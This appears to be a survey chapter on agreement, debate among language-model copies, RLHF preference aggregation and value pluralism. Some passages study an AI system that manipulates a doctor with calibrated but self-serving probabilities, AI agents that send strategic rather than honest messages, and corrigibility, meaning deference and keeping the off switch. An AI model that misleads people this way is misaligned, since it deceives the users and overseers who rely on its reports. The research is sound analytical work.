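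Each side must also meet a stricter standard than calibration. Among the patients for whom the doctor said 40% and the program replied 60%, no rule of an agreed type that uses only the program's data may predict better than the program did. The doctor must meet the same standard with the doctor's own data. Suppose both do and they agree on 60% for some group of patients. If a rule that used both sets of data could improve on 60% for that group, the condition on the rules implies that one side could have improved on it using its own data, which the standard excludes. Collina and colleagues prove that the final predictions are then as accurate as the best rule of the agreed type that uses both sets of data, although neither side sees the other's.

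For rules that add up scores, as in the frailty example, this also gives a new result about ideal Bayesians. Once they agree, their predictions are at least as accurate as those of the best such rule, whatever prior they share.

Two papers from 2026 extend this work. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* studies what two parties should send each other to make a good decision, whether or not their conversation aims at agreement. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* applies conversation calibration to language models that state probabilities to each other. A probability that a model states may be a poor guide for another agent, and the paper identifies conversation calibration as the condition under which the other agent can rely on it.

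### From agreement to alignment

Alice and Rob can satisfy Nayebi's definition by agreeing on something false. If Rob convinces Alice that a harmful reply is harmless, their expectations match just as well as if she had convinced him that it was harmful. Nayebi accepts that the framework does not define safety in absolute terms, and regards this as part of its generality.

Alice and Rob also share the scoring function $f_j$, so they can disagree about which state they are in but not about how good each state is. Nayebi replies that one can treat a person's preferences as hidden facts, which the machine infers from what the person says and does. One can also define $f_j$ to be 1 when a particular action is best and 0 when it is not, so that agreement covers actions as well as beliefs. This works if the machine is unsure what Alice wants, but not if it knows exactly what she wants and pursues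 something else, because the two could then agree about every fact and still have different goals.

The machine may also say things it does not believe. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) points out that agreement protocols, including Nayebi's, assume participants express their true beliefs in every round. It extends these protocols to participants who choose their messages strategically. Nayebi argues that honest, rational agents are the best case, so if agreement is hard for them, it can only be harder for dishonest ones. This is a fair defense of the lower bounds if real tasks resemble the difficult ones in the proofs. It does not support the upper bound, because a proof that honest agents will agree does not show that dishonest ones will.

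Calibration does not solve this problem either, since an AI system can mislead a person with perfectly calibrated predictions. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI system that knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The system's goal is for a person to answer "yes" as often as possible, while the person's goal is to answer correctly.

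For example, 30 of a doctor's 100 patients need a test, but she cannot tell which ones. She orders a test if the chance that it is needed is at least 50%. Without help, she orders none and makes the right decision for 70 patients. A program can identify the patients who need the test, but it is designed to make her order as many tests as possible. It reports "50%" for the 30 who need the test and for 30 who do not, and "0%" for the other 40. Every report is calibrated. The doctor now orders 60 tests but still makes the right decision for only 70 patients.

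The stricter standard in *Collaborative Prediction* would exclude this program, because it could have predicted much better from its own data. But the doctor cannot see those data, so she cannot check this.

Yachbes and Tardos prove that with any number of questions, the person can expect at most 1.5 times as many correct answers as she would get unaided, even if the AI system helps her as much as it can without compromising its own goals. She would get at least half right unaided, so an honest system could at most double her score. In one case with six questions, the ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26. If the questions are independent of each other, as with the 100 patients, she gains nothing.

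In the 2025 version, Nayebi also considers the objection that people disagree most of the time and civilization has survived. Nayebi replies that some tasks, such as running a nuclear power plant, need much closer agreement than others, such as making a sandwich. Nayebi also argues that people should hold AI to a higher standard than they hold each other because they are creating it deliberately.

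In a December 2025 forum post about the results, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi suggests that developers aim for corrigibility instead of trying to give AI systems all human values. Corrigibility means roughly that a system lets people correct it and switch it off. Nayebi's version has five goals, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the assigned task. Because truth ranks above the task, the system should not lie to do the task better.

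One reader of the post objected that a system with strictly ordered goals would in practice consider only the first, because almost any action has some tiny chance of affecting that goal, and even a tiny chance would outweigh all the lower goals. Nayebi replied that the safety goals are tests of the system's next action and involve no long-term forecasts. For example, the system meets the goal of deference whenever it waits for approval. The reader accepted that this works in theory, but thought it would be hard to build a system that ignored the long-term effects of its actions on its safety goals.

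Another reader questioned whether a large number of values is such an obstacle, since a language model might learn most of what there is to know about human values from its training text. People would then only need to indicate which part of that knowledge to act on. Nayebi answered that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader replied that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, and that 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, contain about $10^{15}$ bits. This is a strong point, since even the 98 million bits in the example with a billion states would be a tiny fraction of that. But ordinary text is less likely to help with rare and dangerous states, because people have seldom described them.

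## Copies of a language model that discuss a question

In multi-agent debate, a developer gives the same question to several copies of a language model. Each copy answers alone, reads the other copies' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. After a few rounds, the developer usually takes a vote among their answers. The first answers can differ because a program picks each word at random, using probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next words.

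Copies of a language model are an odd case for the theory of disagreement because they have had the same training and read the same question, so no copy has evidence that the others lack. Omar could learn from Ruth's forecast because it reflected her barometer reading. It is less clear what a copy can learn from another copy's answer, which it might have given too.

### Three models of averaging

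Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, compare such discussions with three older models of how opinions spread through a group. Let $x_i(t)$ be agent $i$'s credence after $t$ rounds. In the DeGroot model, each agent moves to a weighted average of the current credences:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, and each agent's weights add up to 1. This is the linear pooling rule from the case of the two diners, applied repeatedly. Suppose three agents start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and each gives weight 1/2 to its own credence and 1/4 to each of the others.

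| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| After one round | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| After two rounds | 0.619 | 0.600 | 0.581 |

The first agent's first step, for example, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675. Each round reduces the gap between the first and third agents to a quarter of its previous size, so all three approach 0.6. (Discourse sheaves give much the same process when everyone is honest.)

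In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents stay tied to their first opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda)\,x_i(0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the same weights, the three agents settle at about 0.77, 0.60 and 0.43 and never agree.

In the Hegselmann–Krause model, agents heed only opinions within some distance $r$ of their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \text{the average of } x_j(t) \text{ over all } j \text{ with } |x_j(t)-x_i(t)| \le r$$

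If $r$ is 0.25, no agent changes its opinion, because the nearest opinions are 0.3 apart. If $r$ is 0.35, all three agents reach 0.6 after two rounds.

In all three models, each new credence is an average of earlier ones, so no agent's credence can go above the highest starting credence or below the lowest. The formulas also don't depend on whether the claim is true, so the DeGroot agents approach 0.6 either way.

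### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model copies that announce answers instead of credences. Each copy keeps a number for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that number's share of the total. After each round, it adds one to an answer's number for every copy, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose five copies each start with 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If $k$ copies answer correctly, everyone's belief becomes $(3+k)/10$. That is 0.8 if all five are right and 0.3 if none is. On average three are right, so the expected belief is still 0.6. In general, if $p_{i,t}$ is copy $i$'s belief in the right answer after round $t$, then

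$$E[\,p_{i,t+1} \mid \text{everyone's numbers after round } t\,] = p_{i,t}$$

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it hears from, which is true of identical copies that all hear one another.

Before any discussion, a majority vote is right more often than a single copy. In the example, at least three of the five copies are right 68% of the time. The theorem concerns each copy's belief and does not directly cover a vote taken after discussion. One round of discussion in the example lowers the vote's accuracy slightly, to 67%, because the copies have received the same answers and tend to be wrong together.

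Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, both small models by current standards, on seven benchmarks. These covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing a sensible continuation of a passage, and judging which reply people would prefer. The table gives average scores.

| | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
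| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic. The vote scored 99% there and a single copy scored 81%, while five rounds of debate in which every copy read every other ended at 67%. Debate seems to have lowered accuracy, which the theorem does not predict. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and two rounds of the same kind of debate averaged 73.4%. For Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead of debate even when arithmetic is excluded.

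Choi and colleagues also tried making the process favor correct answers. When they stopped Qwen's copies from abandoning a right answer, which requires an answer key, the average score after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. In a version that needs no key, copies kept any answer that matched the majority, and the score was 75%, still below the plain vote.

### Giving better answers more influence

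The expected belief does not change because right and wrong answers have the same influence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies to state their confidence from 0 to 10, to match it to how often they were right, and to take account of the others' confidence. They prove that if more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the example with five copies, suppose three are right and two are wrong, and each right answer counts double because its copy was more confident. The new belief is then (3 + 6)/(5 + 8) = 0.69 instead of 0.60.

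They also changed how the starting answers were chosen, collecting ten and keeping five that differed as much as possible from one another. This raised the share of questions on which at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. It does not make the discussion itself better at finding the truth.

With both changes, the two models beat a plain vote on all eight sets of questions, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. Varied starting answers alone did worse than the vote on the full version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training could have helped for reasons unrelated to confidence, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a version only to pick the best answer from a discussion. With varied starting answers, the version trained on confidence did better than that version in 15 of 16 comparisons.

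Some language models may favor good arguments without such training. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that discussion produced no gain with the older Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting one with Qwen3-4B. To see why, they took written arguments for right and wrong answers, removed every mention of the answer, and showed them to copies of Qwen3-4B and of another model, OLMo 3 7B. Sound reasoning moved the copies further toward the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length. A mathematical model that only counts answers, like the one behind the martingale theorem, cannot represent this effect.

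The benefit is modest. Qwen3-4B averaged 71.6% when twenty copies voted, 74.8% with ordinary debate, and 76.2% with debate among copies that Zhao and colleagues had varied by making small random changes to the model's internal numbers. Discussion can also lead the copies to a wrong answer when a vote would have got it right, and Zhao and colleagues do not conclude that debate is generally better than voting.

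It may therefore make sense to discuss only some questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, debate had a net benefit over a vote of three only when all three starting answers differed. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, let one copy answer alone and consult others only if the probabilities behind its answer indicate low confidence. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way and 86.4% with a vote of seven, which generated almost five times as much text.

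### Opinions that leave the starting range

Pokharel and Dantu tested whether copies of a language model behave like the averaging models. They gave three copies a list of symptoms and asked for the five most likely diseases out of 42, with probabilities. They arranged the copies in a ring, and in each of five further rounds every copy read its own last answer and one neighbour's. They ran each of the ten cases three times for every language model.

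| | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Final group opinion favored the right disease | 43% | 57% | 57% |

A run left the range if some copy's probability for the right disease went beyond all the starting probabilities by more than 0.10. In one run, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. DeGroot agents that all started near 0.60 would have stayed there. The share of runs that left the range depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.02, it was about 75% for all three models.

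Pokharel and Dantu explain the escapes by adding a hidden anchor $b_i$, an opinion that keeps pulling on copy $i$ whatever its neighbour reports:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha \sum_j \big(x_j(t)-x_i(t)\big) + \beta_i\big(b_i - x_i(t)\big)$$

The sum covers the copies that copy $i$ hears from, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ set the strength of the two pulls. If $b_i$ is the copy's first opinion, this is a form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If $b_i$ lies outside the range of the copies' starting opinions, the copy's opinion can leave that range too.

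A formula with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits existing data better, so Pokharel and Dantu fitted the formula to some runs and used it to predict others. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in how opinions moved, against about 5% for the averaging models. For Qwen, it did no better on average than the averaging models, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. They acknowledge that only one language model gave a positive result, and that they inferred the anchor from the answers without finding it inside the model.

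Estimates can leave the range in other ways. Three agents that each start at 0.60 and multiply their odds, as the diners might, would reach 0.77. Copies that did this would count the same symptoms three times. A copy might also grow more confident from considering the question again. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it compared formulas and did not compare copies that talk with copies that revise alone.

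### Whether the copies disagree at all

In the undated draft *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg argues that Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models because their outputs are samples of text, not reports of beliefs. When two copies give different answers, neither has observed anything the other missed. Konigsberg calls this "pseudo-disagreement" and holds that it provides information about the models but not about the world.

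Konigsberg says that a belief needs a subject with a stake in the outcome, but the proof of Aumann's theorem uses only a prior and two partitions. The point about private information is stronger. Copies given the same question have the same partition, so the theorem would require only that they have the same credence. Two copies that each give the right answer with probability 0.6 have the same probabilities, so they meet that requirement even when one says "yes" and the other says "no".

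The copies' answers can carry information about the world even if the copies have no beliefs. Konigsberg compares a model to a thermometer, which tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold, but people still learn the temperature from thermometers. A vote among copies of Qwen raised its score from 81% to 99%, which could not have happened if their answers carried no information about arithmetic.

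The amount of information depends on how often the copies go wrong together. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that can only be guessed roughly. They split each error into a part shared by all copies of a model on that question and a random part. The shared part typically accounted for a fraction $\rho = 0.906$ of the variation in error. The number of independent sources that $N$ copies are worth is

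$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

so thirty copies are worth about 1.1 independent sources. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median model. On any one question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's typical answer, but the typical answer was often far from the truth. Someone who steps on a faulty scale thirty times has the same problem.

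Three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of the copies' answers by 93%, which made the copies look more certain, but left their shared error almost unchanged. Copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved at least as much as those that took part in the discussion.

Konigsberg therefore seems right that most differences between copies are noise, but wrong to reject their answers as evidence. A vote removes the noise and recovers the model's usual answer. This helps a lot in arithmetic, where Qwen's usual answer was nearly always right, but very little with rough estimates, where the error was in the usual answer itself. In both cases, a unanimous group of copies deserves about as much trust as one careful report from the same model. Chang and Chang (2026) similarly warn in *TRACE* that agreement among a model's own samples may reflect the model rather than the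 world.

Using different models helps less than using independent sources would, because models often make the same errors. By Fortuna and Bertalanič's measure, thirty answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent sources. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

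Expressions of agreement between copies of a language model are a poor guide to whether their answers have changed. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates on 50 political and social questions, some of them between copies of GPT-5.6 Terra. In debates between two copies, 92% of replies expressed strong agreement when the copies were told to seek common ground, compared with 17% when they were told to test each position. Yet in every set-up, including those that mixed models, the final answers matched the initial ones more than 90% of the time.

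Qian suggests, but did not test, giving the copies different information or tools instead of making them argue harder. Each copy's answer could then reflect something the others had not seen.

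## Raters who want different things from the same AI system

To train a language model, a company often asks people to read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any reply a single score. The company then trains the language model to produce replies with high scores. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

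Raters may disagree because they want different things, whereas copies of a language model give different answers mostly by chance. One rater may prefer a blunt reply and another a gentle one. If a reward model gives each reply a single score, that score has to combine these preferences in some way, which the model's designers may never have chosen.

### How comparisons become a score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

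$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

The probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, A's minus B's. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. With only two replies, if a share $p$ of raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

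This makes sense if raters share a standard and sometimes make mistakes, since mistakes are more common when two replies are nearly equal. But raters can also be evenly divided because they firmly want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks the reply they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so its score is higher than B's by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. Yet among 100 raters, A's supporters would gain a total of 60 units if A were chosen, while B's supporters would gain 400 if B were chosen.

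If B's supporters preferred it by only 0.1 units, the choices would be the same, but the totals would be 60 for A and 4 for B. So we cannot tell from the comparisons which reply has the higher total. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always rank replies by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

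The option with the higher total utility may not always be the right choice. Adding utilities assumes that a unit means the same for everyone, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's utility should get. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Inconsistency in a rater's choices can indicate how strong their preference is. If each rater in the example followed the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, A's supporters would pick A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters would pick B almost every time. B would then win 56% of the comparisons. But *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that when raters are anonymous and may each make only one comparison, it is impossible to sort them into groups and estimate what each group wants.

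### An accidental Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more than two replies, Bradley–Terry training ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average win rate against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. B ranks first, with an average win rate of 70% to A's 60%, even though most raters prefer A.

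| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.24 |

Most raters prefer A to each of its rivals, but B has the best average and the highest score. The scores imply that 58% of raters would pick B over A, but only 40% do.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the best-fitting scores put replies in the same order as their real average win rates. At those scores, each reply's predicted average win rate must equal its real one, because otherwise changing that reply's score would improve the fit, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes that the model can give every reply any score. Real reward models have to score all replies with one formula, and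 Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this makes a model prefer a reply that every rater thinks is worse.

One argument for choosing B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. The Borda count favors replies that most people find acceptable, although critics say this rewards blandness.

The influence of C is harder to defend. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, yet without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Raters see replies sampled from a language model, which may produce ten versions of one answer and only one of another, so the winner can depend on which replies happen to be sampled. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as copies.

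Raters can also gain by lying. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, then B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. The result can also change when nobody lies, if developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, as many do. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then ranks replies by how many of these majority contests they win. A comes first because it wins both of its contests.

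### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majority opinion does not always produce a winner. Suppose a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a loop even though each rater's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied such votes. Bradley–Terry training gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although every real split is two to one.

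In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. If there are at least three options and two or more voters, no rule for turning the voters' rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

1. The rule produces a consistent ranking, with ties allowed, whatever rankings the voters have.
2. If every voter prefers X to Y, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
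4. No voter is a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts.

Majority voting breaks the first condition when there is a cycle. The Borda count breaks the third, because the lie about C changed the group's ranking of A and B even though nobody changed their own ranking of the two.

*MixDPO* (2026) cites Arrow for the idea that no single rule can fully represent plural values, a looser claim than the one he proved. His theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A rule that also used strength of preference could avoid its conclusion, but would need a way to compare how strongly different people hold their preferences. The theorem also doesn't imply that every rule does badly in every case.

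### Methods that keep the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged how helpful replies were and others judged how harmless they were, with no labels showing which was which. They measured how often each reward model ranked a harmful reply above a safe one when a user tried to trick the chatbot.

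| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply cautiously, by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalizes replies that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Representing the disagreement did not help by itself.

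*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops this approach by adding rough labels of each reply's quality, because comparisons alone do not determine both the average and the spread of a reply's scores.

Another approach is to train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every two replies, the weighted share of models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. If $p$ is the share of people and $\hat p$ the weighted share of models, the error is the average of $(\hat p - p)^2$ over pairs of replies. In the example with 60% and 40%, a model that ranks the replies A, B, C with weight 0.6 and one that ranks them B, C, A with weight 0.4 together have no error, while the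 best single ranking has an error of 0.11.

Halpern and colleagues tested the method with reward models based on Llama 3 8B on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models in place of people's. On all four, two to four reward models together had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve if it always backed one reply in each pair. This comparison slightly favors the group, since one can also read a single model's Bradley–Terry score as a percentage. But a language model trained hard to pursue the higher score will mostly give the favored reply.

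Matching how people choose between two replies doesn't guarantee matching how they choose among three or more. Suppose half of one population ranks the replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second. Developers would have to ask raters to choose among three or more replies to tell the two populations apart.

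A third method, the "maximal lottery", uses no scores and picks replies at random with carefully chosen probabilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that a random rater is at least as likely to prefer the lottery's reply as one picked by any other method. In the Condorcet cycle, the lottery gives each reply a third of the time. When one reply beats every rival, as A does in the earlier example, the lottery always gives that reply, so it does not preserve all disagreement.

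The main advantage of a maximal lottery is a guarantee about average utility. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and others that compares the best possible average with the average a method achieves in the worst case. Let $\eta$ measure how consistently raters pick what they prefer. For large $\eta$, the best possible average can be about $\eta$ times the average from Bradley–Terry training, or more, but it is at most about $\eta/2$ times the average from a maximal lottery. No method can guarantee a lower ratio than the maximal lottery's from one comparison per rater. The ratios grow with $\eta$ because perfectly consistent choices don't show how strongly raters feel.

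With all these methods, the developer must still decide what a user will see. The system could show several replies, let the user pick a point of view, or choose one at random. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) aims to learn from anonymous raters and then adapt to an individual user. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can account for diverse opinions and still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

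### The chance that two agents want incompatible things

A developer might also want to measure how divided a population is. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define misalignment on an issue as the probability that two agents drawn at random have incompatible goals. The agents can be people or AI systems. If each agent has one goal, any two different goals conflict, and $n_g$ of the $n$ agents have goal $g$, the measure is

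$$\frac{\sum_{g<h} 2\,n_g\,n_h}{n(n-1)}$$

Take nine raters and a chatbot. Five raters and the chatbot want it to answer medical questions directly, and the other four raters want it to send people to a doctor. The misalignment is $2 \times 6 \times 4/(10 \times 9)$, or 0.53. If the chatbot changes sides, the split is five to five and the figure rises to 0.56. (Kierans and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.5 for two goals, but this holds only for large populations. In a small one, the rule against drawing the same agent twice makes a noticeable difference.)

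A fuller version multiplies each pair's contribution by how strongly their goals conflict, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by the geometric mean of how much the two agents care about the issue. Kierans and colleagues apply this to a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation program. Using figures they chose for illustration, they calculate a misalignment of 0.09 for groceries, where the program saves the shopper time, and 0.42 for household goods, where it leads her to buy things late at night that she later returns. The same agents can therefore be well aligned on one issue and badly aligned on another, a difference that is lost when an AI system is simply judged "aligned" or not.

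The measure treats all agents as equally likely to be drawn, so a chatbot that talks to millions of people counts the same as one rater. It can also be low when a few people suffer badly. If 95 people out of 100 want a policy that would ruin the other five, the simple version gives 0.10. The fuller version would give an even lower value if the majority cared little about the policy, although their indifference would be a good reason to give way to the minority.

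The model also leaves out beliefs. Two raters who both want patients to recover have compatible goals, even if one thinks direct advice helps and the other thinks it kills people. The result also depends on how one divides life into issues. In an earlier version of the paper, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe this as easy to do by intuition but hard to define rigorously.

### When disagreement among raters is worth keeping

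Some raters disagree because they know different things. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give the example of a rater who checks an AI system's replies for privacy risks. Only she sees that a reply is dangerous, because she knows of other data that an attacker could combine with it. A developer who takes a majority vote would discard her warning.

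Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. They give four reasons why it can improve knowledge:

- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge, and expecting to disagree makes them share more of it.
- Members of a marginalized group who have examined their situation together may recognize things that others miss, such as a veiled insult.
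- People who disagree have to give reasons, and each side looks for evidence that the other would not.
- Disagreement is higher-order evidence, like the pilot's thin air, so a developer who learns that raters were divided should be less confident in a system trained on their answers.

These benefits are greatest when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge of a particular situation. In routine tasks, differences in background may add little. Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that not every minority opinion should be preserved. Belonging to a group does not by itself make someone an expert on the group's problems, so simply recruiting more raters from that group may not help. When a consensus is well justified, giving every view equal space would give outliers too much weight.

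Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend asking raters for their reasons and letting them respond to each other. That would have preserved the warning about privacy, whereas a pairwise calibrated set of reward models would have counted it as one vote among many. But discussion takes time, can cause friction, and can spread mistakes, as it did among copies of a language model. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest controlling who hears from whom, or passing on written reasons without a full discussion.

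Giving reasons is less likely to settle a disagreement in attitude, such as one between raters who prefer blunt replies and raters who prefer gentle ones, than a disagreement in belief. The developer may not know which kind of disagreement its raters have until it asks them.

### Whether disputes about values would end

On one view, even these disagreements would disappear if people knew enough and reasoned well enough. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, call this the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and argue that much thinking about AI alignment depends on it. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together. The idea is attractive because an AI system would not have to copy people's present prejudices or choose between groups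 that are each partly mistaken.

Nothing guarantees convergence. The agreement theorems concern credences, and people who agree on every fact can still want different things, as Ruth and Omar did over the picnic. Leibo and colleagues add that many real disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. Nobody has ever reasoned under ideal conditions, so this evidence is not decisive. For the same reason, nobody can check a developer's claim about what people would want under those conditions, and the developer might use such a claim to override what they actually want. Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for lasting disagreement, since it would have AI act on people's idealized wishes only where those wishes converge.

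Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, suggest treating disagreement as permanent. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, held together by courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise instead of shared values. People can accept a judge's ruling because they accept the procedure, even if they think the ruling is wrong. For AI, they propose four principles:

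1. Systems should have enough information about their setting to behave appropriately in it. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from technical support.
2. Communities should be able to shape the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
3. Systems should keep learning as norms change.
4. Many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share control.

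Leibo and colleagues go further than they need to when they reject the distinction between fact and opinion. Ruth and Omar can settle whether it rained at the station by looking at the gauge, whatever their communities think. The proposal requires only that better information can resolve some disagreements and not others, which Leibo and colleagues accept.

A more serious problem arises when a community's norms harm some of its members, because an AI system customized by that community may help enforce those norms. Someone has to set limits that apply even to communities that reject them, and people disagree about the limits too. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, says developers should put a non-negotiable minimum first and admit that it rules out a great many preferences people really have.

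Leibo and colleagues reply that their view is not relativism. They accept fundamental safeguards and widely held prohibitions, such as the one on war crimes, but defend them as practical ways to protect coexistence rather than as timeless truths. This explains why a society might want limits, but it gives less help in choosing them when a cruel practice is stable, because everyone except the victims may continue to coexist.
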